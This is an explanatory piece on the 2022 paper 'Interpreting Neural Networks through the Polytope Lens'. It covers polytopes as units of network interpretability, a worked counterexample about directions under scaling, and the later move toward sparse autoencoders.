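*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes activation regions, which it calls polytopes, as the basic units for explaining how networks work. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

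A direction's meaning can also change when activations are scaled. When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. The scaling kept the direction of the activations but switched later neurons on or off. They expect directions to keep their meaning within a polytope, because the later layers apply a single affine map there.

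This is exactly true only if the map's offset is zero. Suppose two class scores are 2h and h + 1, where h is a positive activation. The second score is higher at h = 0.5 and the first is higher at h = 2, so scaling h from 0.5 to 2 changes the label even though no neuron switches.

A network has far too many polytopes to interpret one at a time, so Black and colleagues propose grouping neighbouring ones that have similar affine maps. They report that, in image classifiers and language models, polytopes helped to identify parts of the activation space with a single meaning, and polytope boundaries tended to be denser where the meaning changed. They acknowledge that polytopes are "far more difficult to reason about than directions" and need to be more predictive to be worth the effort.

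"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" suggests extending polytopes to smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish by using "soft" polytopes, in which neurons can be partly on. This gives up the exact boundaries and affine maps that make the rules of a ReLU network faithful by construction. Later in 2022, Sharkey and two of his co-authors turned to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into combinations of directions. Sparse autoencoders became a standard tool for interpreting language models, and fewer researchers used polytopes.
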